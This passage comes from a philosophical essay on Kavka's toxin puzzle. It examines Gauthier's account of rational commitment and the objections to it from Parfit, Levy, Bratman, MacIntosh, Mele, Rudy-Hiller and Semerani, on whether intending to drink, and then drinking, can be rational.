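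Parfit suggests that Gauthier could instead say that a disposition makes an action rational only if having the disposition is in your interests when you act. This deals with the coconut case but gives up much of what Gauthier wanted. Being trustworthy helps while you are negotiating an agreement, but often no longer helps when you have to keep your side. Likewise, the intention to drink no longer benefits you once the money is in your account. So Gauthier has to let past benefits count, at least sometimes. Parfit concedes that this has some appeal for promises, where we may think that people who have gained from being trustworthy should accept the burden, but he sees no appeal in it for threats.

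Another of Parfit's examples, taken from Thomas Schelling, is a weaker objection to Gauthier's 1994 theory. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While insane, he burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. As Parfit reads Gauthier, burning them is rational because it results from a disposition that is beneficial to have. But the 1994 test applies to commitments, and taking the drug doesn't commit the man to burning anything. Gauthier can therefore call the burning irrational and still defend drinking the toxin.

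### Cooperation without constraint

In "Twenty-Five On", published in 2013 for a symposium on *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier gave up the idea of the constrained maximizer. Hurley traces the change in *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's selected writings. Gauthier now rejected the assumption that individual actions are rational only if they maximize. He replaced it with Pareto-optimality, which means that nobody could gain without someone else losing. He now said that the rational choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate, provided the other person does too.

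His *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013) makes the same case by comparing simple interactions. In one, people who each maximize reach a Pareto-optimal result without needing to agree on anything. In another they don't, and Gauthier argues that rational people then carry out an agreed outcome, on terms set by a social contract, instead of each looking for the best reply to what the others do.

This theory handles the farming cases easily. If you refuse to return your neighbour's help, you gain at her expense, and if you abandon the lane, you both end up worse off than if you had repaired it. The theory might even restore the risky assurance that the 1994 test excludes because, before anyone knows how your luck will turn out, an unconditional agreement is better for both of you than none.

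Gauthier's new theory of cooperation gives much less support to drinking the toxin. The donor wanted a sincere intention and got one, and he doesn't care whether you drink. If you refuse, you avoid a day's illness and nobody is worse off, so the outcome in which you drink is wasteful by the Pareto standard. Gauthier could reply, as he did in the 1990s, that you can't choose to intend to drink and then refuse. But that reply rests on his theory of intention, not on the new theory of cooperation.

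Some of what he wrote late in life could still apply to a person with no partner. Hurley cites his view that we should judge a way of deliberating by how well, overall, it guides a person to the best results. This standard doesn't involve agreement, and it is close to the one he used in 1994 to defend drinking. Gauthier also argued that some benefits are available only to people who act for reasons other than their own benefit. You can't have the benefits of friendship, for example, if you help your friends only when it benefits you. The million is a little like this, since a person who considers only what drinking will bring her can't form the intention that wins it. But in his late essays, the reasons that friends and promisers act on come from social practices, and no social practice gives the drinker a reason to drink the toxin.

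## Does a good plan make each step in it rational?

Since no partner or social practice gives the drinker a reason, Gauthier's case for drinking depends on a link between the rationality of a plan and the rationality of its last step. If intending to drink and then drinking is the best plan open to you at midnight, he thinks it is still rational to drink at eight. Levy states the link as the general principle that if it is rational to intend to do something later in circumstances you expect, it is rational to do it if those circumstances arise, whatever you prefer by then.

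Most plans with an unpleasant step don't need a principle like this. You put up with the dentist's drill because you will have toothache if you don't, so the benefit of the plan is also a reason for the step. In the toxin case, you get the benefit whether or not you drink. Levy counts Edward McClennen and Gilbert Harman, along with Gauthier, among those who still think drinking is rational. In a chapter also called *The Toxin Puzzle*, Harman (1998) asks whether you will have any reason to drink when the billionaire pays for the intention alone.

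### Levy's parity argument

Levy considers two ways to argue from the rationality of the plan to the rationality of drinking. The first is that the plan is rational because each of its parts is. That would assume what is in dispute, since drinking is one of the parts. It also isn't Gauthier's view. He thinks the plan is rational because of its outcome, which is worth 99 on the earlier figures, against 0 for neither intending nor drinking.

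The other way is to say that each step in a plan is rational because the whole plan is. Levy replies that if we judge a plan by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative plan, we should judge an act the same way, against the alternative act. Once you have the money, drinking leaves you with 99 and refusing leaves you with 100. So the plan is rational, but its last step, drinking, is irrational. Levy sees nothing wrong with that combination, which he calls rational irrationality.

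To resist this, Gauthier would have to show that the support drinking gets from the plan outweighs the advantage of refusing. Levy says that Gauthier gives no explicit argument for this. The closest Levy finds is the claim that people do better overall by sticking to good plans than by always choosing the best next act. Levy replies that even if this is true, good plans might still contain irrational acts.

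Levy is wrong that Gauthier has no argument for moving from the plan to the drinking. In the 1994 essay, Gauthier first defends a way of deliberating that gives him a reason not to compare drinking directly with refusing: people who choose by such comparisons defeat their own aim. Levy also accuses him of inconsistency for admitting that rational irrationality is possible. But in that essay Gauthier concedes only that his imagined objector doesn't contradict himself.

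Still, a narrower version of the criticism survives. Gauthier's argument shows at most that people do better if they deliberate in the commitment-keeping way. It doesn't show that whatever they then decide to do is rational. Levy says that a good plan may lead to some irrational acts, and he can say the same of a good way of deliberating. He also reports that Michael Bratman, a philosopher best known for his work on intentions and planning, likens Gauthier's view to rule-utilitarianism, which judges rules by their results and acts by whether they follow the rules. People have long asked rule-utilitarians why anyone should follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good, and it is hard to see why the drinker shouldn't ask the same thing at eight.

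Levy thinks we can't answer her by saying that an intention is a promise to yourself. Such a promise would be purely self-interested, so breaking it wouldn't be morally wrong, and it has already served its purpose by the time you have the money. At most it gives you a practical reason to look after your overall interests, and you now serve those better by avoiding the illness. Gauthier can't easily use this answer anyway, because in a 1997 paper that Levy quotes, he denies that a rational agent will treat her earlier self like another person with a claim on her. He thinks she needn't give weight to concerns she no longer has.

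### Would you regret refusing?

Bratman thinks planning is central to the kind of life people want, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as a prejudice against planning. *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 1998) points out that we have limited time and attention for reasoning, and that we need to be able to predict our own actions. We would lose much of the benefit of plans if we started from scratch at every step.

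Holton's lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009) lay out Bratman's position, which starts from what Bratman calls the linking principle. Roughly, if you expect to be in rational control of what you do later, you shouldn't settle now on an intention that you think you ought rationally to abandon when the time comes. Gauthier can accept this principle, but he and Bratman disagree about when you ought to abandon an intention.

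On what Holton calls the standard view, whether an act is rational depends on how you rank your options when you act. A defender of "strong resolution" says it depends on how you ranked them when you made the resolution. Bratman objects that this gives too little weight to our agency at the time of action, as though the person were a machine locked into a plan. At eight you control whether you drink but no longer control what you intended at midnight, so you can't then choose "neither intend nor drink".

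But Bratman doesn't accept the standard view as it stands, because it handles temptation badly. Bratman (2005) gives the example of someone who likes wine with dinner but in general prefers one glass to two, because a second would spoil her work afterwards. During dinner, though, she briefly prefers to have a second glass, "just this once". If what she should do depended only on her ranking at that moment, she should drink it, and do the same at nearly every dinner.

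Bratman's answer is to bring in how she will feel later. On his "no-regret" condition, you should stick to your resolution against a present preference only if two things are true:

- if you stick to it, you will be glad at the end of the plan that you did;
- if you don't, you will regret it.

The diner meets both conditions, since she is glad if she stops at one glass and gets her work done, and wishes she had stopped if she drinks a second. The toxin drinker meets neither condition. If she drinks, she spends a day in pain and gains nothing. If she refuses, she ends the day rich and well, and it's hard to see what she would regret. So she should refuse, and since she can foresee this at midnight, it follows from the linking principle that she should not form the intention.

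This gives Bratman an answer that Gauthier's test doesn't clearly provide. Suppose the diner would have had two glasses if she had made no resolution. Keeping the resolution leaves her better off, by her settled ranking, than if she had never made it, so under Gauthier's test she should keep it. But it leaves her worse off by the ranking she has with the bottle in front of her, so under the same test she may drop it. Gauthier would have to say which ranking measures how well her life is going. The problem doesn't arise with the toxin, because the drinker's preferences never change. At midnight, at eight and the day after, she wants the money and doesn't want to be ill.

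Gauthier's best reply is that regret depends on what you think your alternatives were. The drinker, ill but a million dollars richer, will be glad if she compares this with never having made the plan, and sorry only if she compares it with having taken the money and refused to drink. If she accepts Gauthier's theory, she thinks refusing would have been irrational, so she needn't regret not doing it. Bratman can't answer that she *ought* to regret it without assuming that refusing was rational. This weakens regret as an independent test, but it doesn't give her a reason to drink, and even a convinced follower of Gauthier who refused might find it hard to feel very sorry the next day.

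Sticking to a resolution can also seem rational when it fails Bratman's condition. In Holton's example, Yuri is in love with both Tonia and Lara, and vows undying commitment to whichever of them he is with. Everyone involved can see that he should settle on one of them and rearrange his life. But if Yuri is contented by nature, he won't regret whatever he does, and if he is discontented by nature, he will never be glad of it, so either way one half of the condition fails. Failing the condition therefore doesn't prove that you should give up a resolution, and Gauthier could use this to deny that the drinker should. The example doesn't help Gauthier much beyond that, because the drinker has nothing to gain at eight in the morning, while Yuri still has something to gain by sticking to his choice. Both women have stopped trusting him, and he can't build a life with either until one of them trusts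 him again.

Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, reports that Bratman first based the condition on the practical need for stable intentions, and later on an account of agential authority, meaning which of a person's attitudes represent her standpoint. Hinchman's own account is based on self-trust. You form an intention expecting your later self to rely on it, and you can't do that if you foresee asking afterwards how you could ever have trusted it. Someone who had just made herself ill for no reason she could now see would readily ask that. Rudy-Hiller cites Bratman's "The Interplay of Intention and Reason" (2013) for its criticism of Gauthier's test for plans.

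### One minute past midnight

Levy and Bratman compare drinking with refusing. MacIntosh argues that even if we grant everything Gauthier says about ways of deliberating, his position still fails. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. He raised a version of it against Gauthier's 1984 theory, and in 2013 he argued that the 1994 theory doesn't escape it.

MacIntosh makes this argument about Prisoner's Dilemmas and deterrence, but it also applies to the toxin puzzle. Before midnight, you benefit from being someone who keeps commitments, because such a person can form the intention to drink and a straightforward maximizer can't. At midnight the billionaire's scanner checks your intention. A minute later, being someone who keeps commitments has no further benefit in this case and will make you ill for a day. If the best way of deliberating is the one that makes your life go best, you should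 now go back to straightforward maximizing, and you will then refuse the toxin. Since you can foresee this before midnight, you can't form the intention.

MacIntosh thinks the problem arises because your desires stay the same. Gauthier wanted people to evaluate actions differently once they had committed themselves, but he left in place the desires that made the commitment worth having. Once the commitment has brought its benefit, those desires favour a different commitment. Gauthier points out that a person who keeps an assurance still ends up better off than if she had never given it. MacIntosh calls this a consolation and doubts that it helps, since she still knowingly gives up an advantage she could have had. He finds it mysterious how a rational agent with her desires could do that.

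Gauthier replied to MacIntosh in correspondence that if a person's commitments would revert in this way, others would know they were empty, so her way of deliberating can't be the most advantageous one. MacIntosh agrees, but he worries that commitments would revert under the way of deliberating Gauthier describes.

I take it that is too quick.

A defender of Gauthier could fairly reply that "adopt whichever way of deliberating is best from now on" is itself a straightforward maximizer's rule, applied to ways of deliberating instead of acts. Gauthier can say that someone who follows it never had the commitment-keeping way of deliberating. But he then needs a reason why you should keep deliberating in the commitment-keeping way after midnight, and nothing you still stand to gain provides one.

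MacIntosh's own solution is to change the agent's desires. He thinks it is rational to do what best serves the desires you have when you act, and also to replace those desires when having different ones would serve them better. A leader who wants to minimize all harm should come to want to minimize all harm except the harm she has had to threaten in order to deter an attack. If the attack comes, she will most want to retaliate. She has no reason to change back, because that would frustrate her new desires. But she would drop the commitment if she learned that the threat could never have made an attack less likely.

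MacIntosh doesn't discuss the toxin in setting out this theory, but applied to that case, it says that before midnight you come to care more about carrying out your intention to drink than about avoiding a day's illness. Drinking at eight then serves your aims, just as forming the intention did the night before. MacIntosh argues that a fully rational person's desires would change by themselves in such a situation, without a hypnotist or a pill, as her beliefs do when she gets new evidence.

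The comparison with belief is a weak point, since evidence bears on whether a belief is true, but the million doesn't bear on whether drinking is worth wanting. It is also doubtful that the change fits the spirit of Kavka's offer. Rudy-Hiller notes that the puzzle excludes people who enjoy suffering and any appeal to the value some people place on steadfastness for its own sake. Someone who has come to care about drinking because she told herself she would drink is close to valuing steadfastness in that way.

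Gauthier would have to give up a lot to accept MacIntosh's theory. He wanted to show that drinking is rational for someone whose aims never change, but on MacIntosh's theory it is rational only for someone who has acquired a new aim. The theory also makes it rational again to carry out failed threats, including threats of nuclear retaliation, a conclusion Gauthier had spent much of the 1994 essay trying to avoid.

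Gauthier could insist, without changing the drinker's aims, that we judge her plan as a whole and not from partway through. But he can't say this without qualification, because under his 1994 test you should drop a failed threat however good a bet it was. So he has to explain why a threatener may consider what has happened since she made her threat, while the drinker may not consider that she already has the money. He can say that the threatener has learned that her plan went wrong, whereas the drinker's plan is going exactly as she expected. This real difference helps us identify when a plan has failed, but it doesn't explain why the drinker should finish a plan that has already succeeded.

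### Who could form the intention?

These critics mostly ask whether drinking would be rational. Other philosophers ask what stops people from intending to drink. Their answers are relevant to Gauthier's view because he agrees with Kavka that you can't rationally intend to do what you think you will have no good reason to do.

Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, challenges that rule with an imagined man, Ted. A curse makes Ted drink any vial of toxin he comes across, and he controls only whether he does so intentionally. His intentions also persist unless he finds sufficient reason to revoke them. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted can form the intention and win. He will have no good reason to drink, but he has no reason to revoke the intention either, since he will be ill whatever he does. Mele concludes that what rules out an intention is the belief that you won't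 even try to carry it out.

Rudy-Hiller reports that Mele also thought it might not be rational for Ted to carry out his intention. If so, Ted has a rational intention to do something that isn't rational, which Gauthier denies can happen. Gauthier could answer that Ted isn't deciding whether to drink. Like the person on the couch, he is going to swallow the toxin anyway, so his case shows little about people who can choose not to. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) went on to criticise Gauthier and McClennen directly on how rationally forming an intention is connected to rationally carrying it out.

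Rudy-Hiller accepts the example of Ted but explains it differently. He distinguishes normative reasons, which justify an action, from motivating reasons, which explain it by showing what moved the person to act. Learning a murderer's motive helps explain the crime without justifying it. His principle is that you can't intend to do something later if you believe that you will then have no motivating reason that could explain your doing it intentionally. Weak-willed people can satisfy this principle, since they often intend to do things they don't think are justified. Ted can too, because his motive for drinking is that he has formed the intention and has no reason to drop it. Ordinary people can't satisfy it, because they see nothing that would move them to drink.

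If Rudy-Hiller is right, Gauthier's conclusion about the money may be easier to defend than his conclusion about the drinking. Someone who sincerely believes Gauthier's theory expects to think at eight that she has good reason to drink, and that belief could lead her to drink. The principle then doesn't prevent her from forming the intention and collecting the million. But the belief could lead her to drink even if it were false, so collecting the money would not show that drinking is rational.

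Rudy-Hiller allows that ordinary people sometimes do things out of wilfulness, merely because they intended to. If an intention can be motive enough for them, it isn't obvious why, on his account, a sufficiently stubborn person couldn't win the money. He could reply that she, unlike Ted, has a strong reason to drop the intention, but stubborn people often stick to their intentions despite such reasons.

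That reason against drinking is central to how Semerani (2025) restates the problem in *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*. The abstract of this talk uses the term "state-given" for reasons to have an intention that aren't reasons to do what you intend. *Reasons to Intend* (2016) compares them to the reason you would have to believe that someone is a good president if believing it would help you get a job. You can't form the belief for that reason, and it seems you can't form an intention for a state-given reason either.

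Semerani rejects three explanations of why people can't intend to drink: that state-given reasons aren't real reasons for intentions, that we can intend only what we see some reason to do, and that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. Semerani points out that we can intend to do things we have reasons against doing. We can also form an intention for a state-given reason when we have no particular reason to do the thing intended. If the billionaire paid you to intend to raise your left hand at noon tomorrow, you could probably form that intention. But we can't form an intention for a state-given reason when we have reasons against the act, and Semerani thinks nobody has properly explained why.

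Gauthier's explanation is that you can't intend to drink as long as you think the illness will be a decisive reason to refuse. He is therefore committed to predicting that once you are convinced that refusing is no longer among the options you should consider at eight, intending to drink should be about as easy as intending to raise your hand, provided the prize is worth more to you than avoiding the illness. If people who sincerely accepted his theory still couldn't form the intention, something other than their beliefs about what is rational would have to be stopping them.
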